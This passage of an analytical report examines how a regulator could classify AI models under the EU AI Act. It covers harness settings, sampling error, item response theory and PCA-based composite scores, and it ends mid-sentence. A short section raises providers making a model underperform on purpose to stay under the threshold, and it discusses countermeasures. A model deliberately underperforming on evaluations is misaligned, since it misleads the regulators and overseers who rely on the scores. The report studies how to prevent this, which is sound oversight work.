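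OpenAI had already argued for testing models at their best settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the history grew too long. OpenAI trains and sells its models with settings that keep the reasoning and condense the history instead, and enabling both raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

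The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives Claude Opus 5's score as 30.2%. If Opus 5 were the reference model, GPT-5.6 Sol would fail with its official score of 7.8% and pass with 38.3%. This shows that a harness can be the same for everyone and still suit one company's models better than another's. It doesn't prove that Sol is the stronger model, because OpenAI chose the settings behind the higher score and the public games seem to be somewhat easier.

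However, a model's best settings can make its score misleading if they include a harness built for the test. The Decoder reported when the benchmark came out that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of that 97.1% reflects the work of the people who wrote the harness. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings available to all of a provider's customers. He accepts that allowing them creates "a potential parity issue" but thinks it is tolerable if testers report the settings and cost.

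Chollet's rule suits the AI Act better than strictly equal settings do, because a test that disables a feature every customer gets will understate what a model can do. The regulator could run the reference model and the model being classified in a shared harness and in their providers' generally available ones, then use each model's best result. The shared harness is worth keeping because a provider's own harness isn't always the best one for its model.

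The main drawback is cost. ARC Prize spent between about $17,000 and $50,000 on each Astra run, far above the suggested limit of $1,000 per benchmark. Applying the same spending cap to both models would keep the comparison affordable, but the cap would have to be high enough for both to finish most tasks.

### Who runs the tests and whose result counts

Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether providers or the regulator should run the tests. It is cheaper for providers to run them, because most run these benchmarks anyway. But a provider whose model is near the threshold benefits from a low score for that model and a high one for the reference model, so the regulator should at least test the reference model.

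A provider could also make its model underperform on purpose. To counter this, Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores. They would also rely on the damage that a low score does to a model's reputation.

If the regulator gets a substantially better result using the methods the provider claims to have used, the regulator's result prevails. The rule doesn't define "substantially", and it doesn't cover a regulator that gets a better result with a different harness. It also doesn't cover cases like R1's, where the provider's published scores were much higher than the independent ones. The higher score should normally count in that case too, because a badly run test can easily understate a model's ability but rarely overstates it. The exceptions are when the provider trained on the questions or used a harness built for the benchmark.

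To avoid the provider's conflict of interest, an independent tester could run both models. ARC Prize runs models on its own benchmarks, using hidden questions, because the scores that providers report are often based on different prompts and data. But an independent tester can still choose poor settings, as the dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Before the score has any legal effect, a regulator using such a tester should let the provider see the settings and the share of unfinished answers, and request a rerun.

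## Testing on a sample of a benchmark's questions

To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would test models on only 50 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks and on the lite version of MLE-bench. But a model's score on a sample of questions can differ from its score on the whole benchmark, and that difference can change the model's classification if its score is near the threshold.

Testing on even 50 tasks can be expensive. Princeton University's leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified Mini* lists 33 results on a sample of that size. The cheapest run cost $4.16 and solved none of the tasks, and the most expensive, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, cost about $1,790. Three results, all from Opus models, exceeded the suggested limit of $1,000 per benchmark. These figures don't account for savings from caching, so the actual costs may have been lower. At the rate of the most expensive run, all 500 tasks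 would have cost about $18,000.

### Where the 50 tasks come from

Hobbhahn and colleagues have published a 50-task list for this purpose, but accounts of how they picked the tasks conflict. The Princeton leaderboard describes the 50 as a random subset. The documentation for the testing tool EvalScope (*SWE-bench_Verified_mini*) describes them as "carefully selected" to keep the full set's spread of difficulty, performance and test pass rates.

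The size of the sampling error depends on which account is right. Suppose a model solves 90% of the easier half of the tasks and 10% of the harder half, so that its true score is 50%. A random sample of 50 tasks might include 30 easy ones and overstate the model's score. Taking exactly 25 tasks from each half would prevent that imbalance and reduce the typical error from about 7 points to about 4.

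The 33-model trial left out SWE-bench Verified, so it doesn't show how closely scores on the 50 tasks match full scores. Checking this would require running several models on all 500 tasks and comparing each model's full score with its score on the 50. The harness would have to stay the same, because on the Princeton leaderboard Claude Sonnet 4.5 with high reasoning effort scores 72% in one entry and 40% in another, apparently with a different harness.

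Faulty tasks add to the uncertainty. OpenAI's audit implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty, so a random sample of 50 would contain about eight of them, but could easily contain five or eleven. The highest score a model could fairly reach would be 90% with five faulty tasks and 78% with eleven.

### The standard error

The standard error, or typical chance error, of a score depends on the score itself and on the number of questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, it is

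$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A model scores either 1 or 0 on each question. The variance of that score is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of questions the model gets right, and it is largest when *p* is one half. Averaging over *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*. The standard error is the square root of the result, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

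| Benchmark | Questions or tasks | Standard error at a score of 50% | Standard error at a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench lite | 22 | 10.7 points | 6.4 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50-task sample | 50 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, all tasks | 500 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| MATH level 5 | 1,324 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

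A score falls within one standard error of the true value about two-thirds of the time, and within two standard errors about 95% of the time. A model that solves half of the 50 tasks could therefore have a true success rate from about 36% to 64%.

A model's score on GPQA Diamond has a standard error even when the regulator runs all 198 questions. The AI Act is about capabilities, and the benchmark could have contained 198 other questions of the same kind, on which the model would have scored slightly differently. The luck of which questions it contains wouldn't matter if the law defined high capability as a certain score on those 198.

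When the 50-task sample is used only to estimate the score on the full 500 tasks, the error is slightly smaller, about 6.7 points, because the sample already contains a tenth of them.

Real data agree well with the formula. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) drew random samples from 19 benchmarks. The sample score differed from the full score by an average of 4.8 points with 50 questions and 2.1 points with 200. (The average difference is about four-fifths of a standard error.) These results are a reasonable guide to how well a random 50 tasks would work, but they don't show how well Hobbhahn's particular 50 do.

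### More runs or more questions

Part of the error comes from the model, which may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. On the Princeton leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and 68% on two runs of the same 50 tasks, a difference of seven tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 also ran twice and scored 24% both times.

Repeating the test averages out this randomness, but it doesn't help if the sample happens to contain unusually easy tasks. If *q* is the model's chance of solving a given question, and it tries each of the *n* questions *K* times, then

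$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{variance of } q \text{ across questions} + \frac{\text{average of } q(1-q)}{K}\right)$$

Only the second term shrinks with more runs. For the earlier example of a model that solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the first term is 0.16 and the second is 0.09 divided by *K*. On GPQA Diamond, the three runs that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose would cut the standard error from 3.6 points to 3.1. An unlimited number of runs would cut it only to 2.8.

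Repeating GPQA Diamond makes sense because it has no more questions to add, but SWE-bench Verified has 450 tasks outside the sample of 50. For this model, running the 50 tasks three times would give a standard error of 6.2 points, while running 150 different tasks once would give 4.1 points for about the same money. Hobbhahn and colleagues don't say how many times to run the agent benchmarks. A regulator that can afford more than one run of the 50 tasks should generally add new tasks rather than repeat the same ones.

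### Comparing two models on the same questions

Comparing a model with a reference model requires estimating the error in the difference between their scores. If two models each score about 50% on separate samples of 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, because it combines the sampling errors of both scores. If both models get the same 50 tasks, much of the sampling error cancels out, because an easy sample raises both scores.

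To take advantage of this, the regulator compares the models task by task. Suppose the new model solves 28 of the 50 tasks and the reference model solves 24. They both solve 21, only the new model solves seven, and only the reference model solves three. The 40 tasks on which they agree contribute nothing to the difference. If *b* is the share that only the first model solves and *c* the share that only the second solves, the standard error of the difference is

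$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Here *b* is 0.14 and *c* is 0.06, so the standard error is 6.2 points. The new model's 8-point lead is weak evidence that it is better, but stronger than it would look with a standard error of 10 points.

Comparing two models task by task gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their scores, especially when they tend to solve the same tasks. In the original SWE-bench experiment, Claude 2 solved 110 tasks and SWE-Llama 13B solved 91, with only about 38 in common. The standard error of the difference is about 14 tasks if the two totals are treated as independent, and comparing task by task reduces it only to about 11.

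Testing on a sample works only if the regulator has the reference model's result on every question, not just a published total. It also doesn't work if each provider chooses its own sample.

### When the formula breaks down

The usual way of turning a standard error into a margin of error assumes that chance errors follow a bell curve, which they don't when there are few questions or the score is near 0% or 100%. One entry for OpenAI's o3 on the Princeton leaderboard solved none of the 50 tasks. The formula gives a standard error of zero for that score, as if the result were certain, but a model with a true success rate of 6% would solve none of the 50 about one time in twenty. For a model that solves 49 of 50, the margin of error extends to 102%.

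The bell curve can also overstate the evidence for a lead. In the example above, the models disagreed on ten tasks and the new one won seven. If the two were equally good, each of the ten tasks would be like a coin toss, and the new model would win seven or more 17% of the time. The bell curve gives about 10%. For samples this small, the regulator should use the exact coin-toss calculation. The error in the composite score, which combines several benchmarks, is a further problem.

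### Choosing informative questions

Some researchers try to do better than a random sample by picking questions that reveal more about a model. A question that every model gets right reveals nothing about which is better. Many of these methods use item response theory, a statistical technique from educational testing. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, give its basic formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

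$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\theta + \beta}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, while α and β describe the question. A higher β makes the question harder, and a higher α makes it separate weak and strong models more sharply. For example, if α and β are both 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of answering correctly and a model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance. If α and β are both 3, the chances are 50% and 95%.

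1. Researchers collect the right and wrong answers of many existing models on the whole benchmark.
2. They find the values of α, β and θ that best explain those answers.
3. A new model answers only a sample of the questions. With the α and β of each question held fixed, its answers give an estimate of its ability.
4. The formula then predicts how the new model would do on each question it hasn't seen, and these predictions fill in the rest of its score.

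tinyBenchmarks, from 2024, used this approach to predict scores to within about 2% from 100 questions. It groups questions with similar α and β, takes one from each group, and blends the weighted score on those with the prediction from the formula. metabench, from 2025, divides the range of abilities into bands and picks the most informative question for each band. It needs results from a large number of models to work well, as Bowyer and colleagues point out.

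The formula assumes that, among models of equal ability, success on one question doesn't help predict success on another. Real questions overlap, so two that test the same fact provide less information than two unrelated ones. *Enough is enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore discounts the information that each extra question adds.

In *MetaEval*, Wang, Wu and colleagues also look at which wrong option a model chose. They report an average error of 1.2% on MMLU-Pro using about 300 of its questions (2.5%). A random sample of that size would be off by about two points on average. But they picked their training models at random from 213 on a public leaderboard and tested the method on the rest, so the test models were about as strong as the training models.

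Adaptive methods, such as Fluid Benchmarking (2025), go further and choose questions to suit each model, for example by asking harder questions after right answers. This can reduce the number of questions needed and allow the test to stop early. However, it works poorly for comparisons with a reference model, because the two models would mostly answer different questions. The regulator would lose the task-by-task comparison and have to rely on the statistical model to put both on one scale.

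### Placing a model against a family of reference models

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *STEM*, use Alibaba's Qwen3 family as reference models instead of a single model. They chose it because it has eight models of the same general design, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. They run all eight on a benchmark and keep the questions that every model below a certain size gets wrong and every model from that size up gets right, so that each question marks a particular model size.

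An unknown model then answers an equal number of questions from each step. If it does well up to the step for the 8-billion-parameter model and badly after that, its ability is close to that model's. This would suit a regulator, who could choose one of the eight models as the reference model and see directly whether a new model reaches its level. The method can't measure how far a model is above the largest Qwen3 model, but the regulator wouldn't need that measurement if the threshold were within the range of the eight models.

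The weakness of this method is that it assumes larger models are better. On GPQA, Qwen3-8B scored 44.4% and the larger Qwen3-14B scored 39.9%. Hu and colleagues suspect that such reversals come from memorised questions. But the scores are all multiples of 1/198, so they evidently come from the 198-question Diamond set, and the gap is only nine questions. The standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so chance alone could explain it. Chance will also cause the selection to exclude some good questions and include some bad ones.

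Hu and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B and GLM4-9B, two small models well within the Qwen3 range. They also had the models answer without step-by-step reasoning, which the reference-model test allows. A question that separates 14-billion-parameter models from smaller ones under those conditions may separate models at a different size, or not at all, once they are allowed to reason.

### Why chosen samples fail on stronger models

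All these methods learn from models that researchers have already tested, but a regulator often has to test a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues studied this case with 11 methods and 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models.

The first experiment used data from a random three-quarters of the models to predict the scores of the rest from 50 questions each. A repeat of the experiment used data from only the weaker half of the models to predict the scores of the top 30%. The table shows the average difference, in points, between a model's predicted score and its score on the full benchmark.

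| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Item response theory, as in tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random sample with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The method that did best on models similar to those it learned from was off by almost 13 points on stronger ones, and quadrupling the number of questions barely reduced the error. It had learned how sample scores relate to full scores among weak models, and that relationship didn't hold for strong ones. Item response theory did much better on the stronger models, but it no longer did better than a plain average.

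The only method that still beat the plain average was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which starts from the average on a random sample and corrects for the sample's difficulty. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of 50 questions drawn from 500. Based on other models' results on each question, AIPW predicts that this model should get 55% of the sampled questions right but only 50% of the rest, so the sample was a little easy. AIPW multiplies the 5-point difference by 0.9, because nine-tenths of the questions are outside the sample, and lowers the score to 55.5%. Poor predictions do little harm because their errors tend to cancel. The gain on stronger models was modest, 12.6% with 50 questions and 2.3% with 200.

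For stronger models, Zhang and colleagues found that a plain random sample with twice as many questions beat every method, with an average error of 3.1 points for 100 random questions against 4.0 for AIPW with 50. They write that this is also true among similar models, but their averages don't support it. Among those models, the best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 questions, while 100 random questions gave 3.3.

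Bowyer and colleagues replied in May 2026 with a method that picks questions closely related to the total score but not to each other. With 10% of the questions, its typical error was 1.9 points on models similar to those it was trained on, against 3.5 for a random sample. When they trained it on the weaker half of the models and tested it on the top 30%, its error rose to 11.4 points, against 3.8 for a random sample, which confirmed the objection.

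A regulator mainly needs to know which of two models is ahead, so their results on rankings are even more relevant. Among the stronger models, the new method put about 24% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 12% for a random sample. Bowyer and colleagues also noticed that the new method's predictions tend to be too low near the top of the range. A regulator relying on it could therefore underrate the models the rules are meant to cover.

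A model from an unfamiliar company is much less of a problem. When Bowyer and colleagues left out a whole family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, and then tested the method on it, the error stayed at 1.9 points. *BayesAME* (2026), a newer method, also tests similar and stronger models separately.

The objection is less serious if the reference model is a border model. Several stronger models already exist, and the regulator can include them when it chooses the questions, so a new model close to the threshold falls within the range of known models. If the reference model is the leading model, any model that beats it falls outside that range. Even with a border model, the regulator would have to choose the questions again at every review, and the first model of a new kind could still surprise it, as reasoning models did in 2024.

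A random sample avoids these problems and is easier to explain to a provider that disputes its classification. The regulator could run the reference model once on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and keep each result. It could then draw a fresh random sample for every new model and still compare the two models task by task. A provider that wanted a low score would no longer know in advance which tasks to fail.

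## Combining the scores into one number

The regulator needs a rule for combining each model's benchmark scores, because a model can beat the reference model on some benchmarks and lose on others. In the 33-model trial, Qwen2.5-72B did better than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5 but worse on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval. Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the scores in a weighted sum, using weights from a statistical method called principal component analysis (PCA).

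### How principal component analysis works

If there are only two benchmarks, one in science and one in mathematics, each model can be shown as a point on a graph, with its science score on the horizontal axis and its mathematics score on the vertical axis. Models that are good at one subject tend to be good at the other, so the points form a long, narrow cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component is the straight line through this cloud along which the points are most spread out. A model's position on the line is a single number that can replace its two scores.

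Combining the scores into one number loses some information, because two models at the same position along the line can lie on opposite sides of it, one better at science and the other at mathematics. A second component, at right angles to the first, measures that difference. Four benchmarks give four components, which can't be drawn directly, but the calculation is the same.

1. For each benchmark, calculate the models' average score and the standard deviation, which measures how widely their scores are spread around the average.
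2. Standardise each score by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A standardised score of 1 then means one standard deviation above average on any benchmark.
3. Find the four weights that make the weighted sum of the standardised scores vary as much as possible from model to model. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variation.
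4. For each model, multiply the standardised scores by these weights and add the results.

If $x_i$ is a model's score on benchmark *i*, $m_i$ the average, $s_i$ the standard deviation and $a_i$ the weight, then

$$\text{composite score} = \sum_i a_i \, \frac{x_i - m_i}{s_i}$$

The table works this out for GPT-4o, using averages and standard deviations calculated from the trial's published scores.

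| Benchmark | Average of 33 models | Standard deviation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, standardised | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 57.4% | 20.3 points | 73.5% | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| GPQA Diamond | 39.3% | 15.3 | 43.9% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| MATH level 5 | 44.5% | 21.7 | 47.6% | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| HumanEval | 72.5% | 23.5 | 90.2% | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

The contributions add up to 0.99, which is the threshold. MMLU-Pro and HumanEval account for more than three-quarters of the total because GPT-4o was only slightly above average on the other two benchmarks.

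### The formula and two worked scores

The averages, standard deviations and weights are fixed numbers, so they can be merged into one formula. With scores written as fractions of 1, it is

$$2.60 \times \text{MMLU-Pro} + 3.27 \times \text{GPQA Diamond} + 2.30 \times \text{MATH level 5} + 1.98 \times \text{HumanEval} - 5.25$$

For GPT-4o this gives 1.911 + 1.436 + 1.095 + 1.786 − 5.25, or about 0.98. The published score is 0.993, and the difference comes from rounding the weights. For Qwen2.5-72B, with scores of 0.714, 0.449, 0.603 and 0.823, it gives 1.856 + 1.468 + 1.387 + 1.630 − 5.25, or about 1.09. The published score is 1.108.

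Qwen therefore passes, mainly because of its mathematics score. Its 12.7-point lead on MATH level 5 adds 0.29, and its one-point lead on GPQA Diamond adds 0.03. It loses 0.16 on HumanEval and 0.05 on MMLU-Pro, which leaves it 0.11 ahead.

A provider can do this calculation for a new model without statistical software, as long as the regulator keeps the formula fixed. If the regulator reran the PCA whenever a new model came out, the averages and weights would change, and so would every model's score and the threshold.

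### Why a point on GPQA Diamond counts for more

The weights on the standardised scores, scaled to sum to 1, are 0.264 for MMLU-Pro, 0.251 each for GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, and 0.233 for HumanEval. They are nearly equal because each benchmark is correlated with the other three to a similar degree. If one benchmark had little relation to the rest, its weight would be much smaller.

In the final formula, one percentage point on GPQA Diamond adds 0.0327 to the combined score and one on HumanEval adds 0.0198, so a point on GPQA Diamond counts about 1.65 times as much. Most of this difference comes from standardising the scores. The models' scores had a standard deviation of 15.3 points on GPQA Diamond and 23.5 on HumanEval, so a one-point lead on GPQA Diamond is larger relative to the usual differences between models.

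This gives a benchmark more weight per point when models score close together on it, whether or not the skill it tests matters more. Graduate-level science counts 1.65 times as much as programming because of which 33 models were in the trial and how well each test run went, not because anyone decided it should.

### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed using PCA this way in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. A scaling law describes how a model's performance improves with the compute used to train it. Researchers normally find one by training similar models of different sizes, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead used existing models.

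They collected scores for 77 open models from 21 families, such as Llama 2 and Qwen, on eight standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages. Less than 1% of the scores were missing. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores between models, and the first three explained about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mostly programming.

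They claim that all the families share these few underlying capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into them. Within a family, the score on the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. To test the claim, they fitted the relationship on weaker models and predicted how stronger ones would do on other tasks. For example, this predicted GPT-4's results on two sets of agent tasks. This partly supports the trial's decision to leave out agent benchmarks, but each of those tests included only one or two models, and the tasks date from 2023.

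Ruan and colleagues also convert a model's capability into the compute that a model from a chosen family would need to match it. With Llama 2 as that family, a regulator could express a threshold in "Llama 2-equivalent" operations, which would correct the EU's compute threshold for differences in training efficiency. But the conversion would have to extend well beyond any model in the family. The smallest Llama 2 model took 8.4 × 10^22 operations to train, and the largest has ten times as many parameters, so it probably took less than a tenth of the legal threshold of 10^25.

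The JRC proposal uses the method for a different purpose. Ruan and colleagues used three components for most of their predictions and set no pass mark, while the proposal's composite score uses only the first component. Most of the models they studied were older ones that don't reason at length, and they list the use of more computation when answering as a topic for future work.

### Whether the first component measures general capability

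In the trial, the first component, which is the relevant one for the composite score, explained 69% of the variance. The figure was nearly 80% in the earlier work and would be about 25% if the four benchmarks were unrelated. A share of 69% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.59 between pairs of benchmarks. The second and third components explained 18% and 6%, bringing the total to 93%, compared with 97% in the earlier work. This total is less informative because, with only four benchmarks, three components would explain about 75% of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated.

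So about 31% of the variation between models doesn't affect their composite scores. Some of it comes from chance and failed runs, but some comes from real differences, such as one model being better at mathematics and another at programming. The legal question is whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and a provider could reasonably object that its model matches them only in some fields.

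Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the first component as "general capabilities". This fairly describes what it measures, since all four weights are positive and nearly equal. But any set of positively correlated benchmarks will produce a first component like this, so it doesn't show that models have one underlying ability.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the pattern. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at very different tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

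When Epoch AI ran a PCA on the data behind its own index, the first component explained about half the variance and again had only positive weights. Epoch AI also found a much weaker second component, on which Anthropic's Claude models stand out, and treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world. If that is right, a strong composite score on four benchmarks is weaker evidence of a model's other abilities, and weakest for abilities that developers haven't worked on.

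Earlier studies don't establish how many abilities there are. Ruan and colleagues cite one in which a single factor explained 85% of performance and another in which three factors explained 82% of the variation. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that such results can be unstable because the models and benchmarks keep changing. They also caution that nobody has fully shown how to interpret the components.

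### How failed runs changed the weights

The trial calculated its weights from all 33 models, including those whose runs had failed. A model's failed run therefore affects its own score and also the averages, standard deviations and weights used to score every other model.

Five models scored below the guessing level on a multiple-choice benchmark. Repeating the PCA on the published scores without them raises the share of variance explained by the first component from 69% to about 78%. Qwen2.5-72B stays ahead of GPT-4o, but its lead shrinks from 0.115 to about 0.03.

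Google's Gemma 2 9B probably had a failed run too, since it scored 22.0% on HumanEval while the 27B version scored 70.7%. If it is also left out, the first component explains about 81% of the variance, Qwen falls about 0.13 below GPT-4o, and eight models reach the threshold instead of nine. The standard deviation on HumanEval drops from 23.5 points to under 10, so a point on HumanEval now counts for more than a point on GPQA Diamond. This lowers Qwen relative to GPT-4o because Qwen is weaker at programming.

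So one suspicious score from a small model far from the threshold is enough to determine how Qwen is classified. A regulator using PCA therefore has to check the runs of every model in its table, including the weak ones. The result doesn't show that GPT-4o is better than Qwen, since the two are close on any weighting.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested something similar by removing models at random and found the ranking very stable. With ten models removed, its average Kendall's tau with the original ranking was 0.993, where 1 means identical order. This is equivalent to about two of 528 pairs of models swapping places. But removing ten models at random takes out fewer than two of the six suspect models on average, so most of the distortion remains. Even when a ranking is stable overall, models on either side of the threshold can still swap places.

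### A plain average, or weights set by experts

Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler method. The regulator puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average, with weights based either on the PCA or on its own view of how important each benchmark is. In the trial, the PCA weights were almost exactly a quarter each, so the result was essentially a plain average. They think this loses very little, and they recommend it to a regulator that wants the simplest reasonable method.

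The trial's scores support them. GPT-4o averages 63.8%, and the same nine models are at or above that figure. Qwen2.5-72B is just above it at 64.7%, and Mistral Large is just below it at 63.5%. The top 20 models are in the same order as under the composite score.

A plain average is easier to explain than the PCA formula, and one model's failed run can't change another model's score. But the two methods can give different results. Suppose a new model matches GPT-4o on two benchmarks but scores five points higher on GPQA Diamond and seven points lower on HumanEval. The model would pass by about 0.02 under the PCA formula and fail by half a point under the plain average.

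The plain average works less well when the benchmarks have very different ranges. On MLE-bench, o1-preview won medals nearly twice as often as GPT-4o, but in a plain average of six benchmarks that advantage would add only 1.4 points. Standardising the scores would give the difference more weight if other models' medal rates were also close together.

Expert weights would let the regulator say openly which abilities matter most. For example, experts worried about cyberattacks might count HumanEval twice, which in the trial would make Qwen2.5-72B fall below GPT-4o. If they counted MATH level 5 twice instead, Mistral Large would rise above GPT-4o. Both choices are easy to defend, and anyone with the scores can work out beforehand which companies would benefit.

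PCA makes it harder to choose weights with a particular company in mind, which is an advantage when the result has legal consequences. But its weights reflect only how the scores vary together, so a benchmark that tested a dangerous skill would get a low weight if that skill had little to do with the others. The regulator can still influence the weights through its choice of benchmarks, because adding a second mathematics test would give mathematics more weight in the first component.

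### How Epoch AI's index works

The PCA formula and the plain average both need a score for every model on every benchmark. Epoch AI's index, by contrast, can compare models that took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

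$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

This formula is close to the item response formula for single questions, but it applies to whole benchmarks. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. In their results, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of about 33% for GPT-4o and 88% for GPT-5.

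A computer program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because the method can only link two benchmarks if enough models have scores on both. The scale has no natural zero, so they set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark. The published index uses the same method but a scale with larger numbers.

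The curve also gives more weight to points near the top of a benchmark than to points in the middle. Going from 90% to 95% requires as much extra capability as going from 50% to about 68%, whereas the JRC formula counts five points the same everywhere. The extra weight makes sense if the last few questions are the hardest, but less so if their answer key has errors.

The main benefit for a regulator is being able to replace a saturated benchmark without starting again. The old and new benchmarks would be on the same scale as long as some models had been tested on both. With the JRC formula, the regulator would have to run the new benchmark on the reference model and every model in its table, then calculate new weights.

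The index still reduces each model to one number, which fits the benchmark scores well but not exactly. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explains 81% of the variation on average. On SWE-bench Verified, it predicts too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Many of their scores come from outside sources that used different test settings, which a regulator trying to treat providers equally would want to avoid.

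The two methods can disagree about models near the threshold. On Epoch's published index, Llama 3.1 405B is about level with GPT-4o, but in the trial it is 0.47 below. A provider in Meta's position would have good reason to prefer one method, and its competitors might prefer the other. Independence also matters, because Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, paid for the work and employs two of its five authors.

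### Rating tasks by difficulty

In a companion JRC study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reject simple averages of benchmark scores because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how many points a model can get by guessing. They also ask a different question, whether a model is general-purpose at all, which comes before whether it has high-impact capabilities.

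The framework uses a procedure called Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), which covers more than 16,000 tasks from existing benchmarks. A language model uses written criteria to rate how much each task demands of particular abilities. For example, a puzzle might need a lot of logical reasoning but little searching through information. The framework covers four areas: attention and search, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

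To measure a model's logical reasoning, the tester groups the tasks by the level of reasoning they require and leaves out those that require more of some other ability. The model's score is the level at which it succeeds half the time. This score is a position on a scale of difficulty, so it doesn't depend on how other AI models did, and the regulator doesn't need a reference model.

Burden and colleagues would like to tie the scale to human performance, so that one person in 1,000 could solve a level 3 task and one in 100,000 a level 5 task. Confirming level 5 directly would mean testing about 100,000 people, so they suggest estimating it from easier tasks or recruiting experts. They would also have to decide which people to compare the models with, since a group of scientists and a sample of the general public would give different scales.

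The last step is to combine the levels into one number. Three kinds of average were tested on 15 models. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean multiplies the levels and takes a root, and the harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. Both of these penalise a model for a weak area, the harmonic mean more heavily. For levels of 2 and 6, the three means are 4, about 3.5, and 3.

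| Threshold | Models that pass, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 8 |
| 3.5 | 8 |
| 4.0 | 4 |
| 4.5 | 1 |

The counts are the same for all three averages because most of the models were about equally strong in every area. The threshold mattered much more. Burden and colleagues suggest that a threshold of 4.0 fits people's intuitions and give GPT-4o as an example of a model that meets it. But in their results GPT-4o scores 3.90 and fails, while a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scores 4.13 and passes.

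They also tried requiring a minimum level in each area instead of averaging. If a model has to reach the threshold in every area, a single weak area excludes it. They suggest requiring the minimum in about three out of four areas, since even the best models have occasional gaps.

The type of average can still matter when two models are close. Applied to the 33-model trial, the geometric mean puts Mistral Large at 61.2% and GPT-4o at 61.0%, so Mistral Large would pass. The harmonic mean also puts it ahead. GPT-4o is stronger on three of the four benchmarks, but these averages give more weight to its low mathematics score.

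A regulator could also use the difficulty scale to identify high-impact capabilities, but it would still have to decide what level is high enough. Article 3(64) defines that level by the most advanced models, so the regulator would have to measure those models on the scale and raise the threshold as they improved. This would again require a reference model, but the regulator could change the benchmarks without changing the scale.

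## How the choice of benchmarks changes the classification

Besides removing models from the 33-model trial, Hobbhahn and colleagues removed benchmarks and ranked the models again, using Kendall's tau as before to measure how much the order had changed.

Kendall's tau looks at every possible pair of models. If both rankings put the same model of a pair ahead, the pair agrees, and otherwise it disagrees. Then

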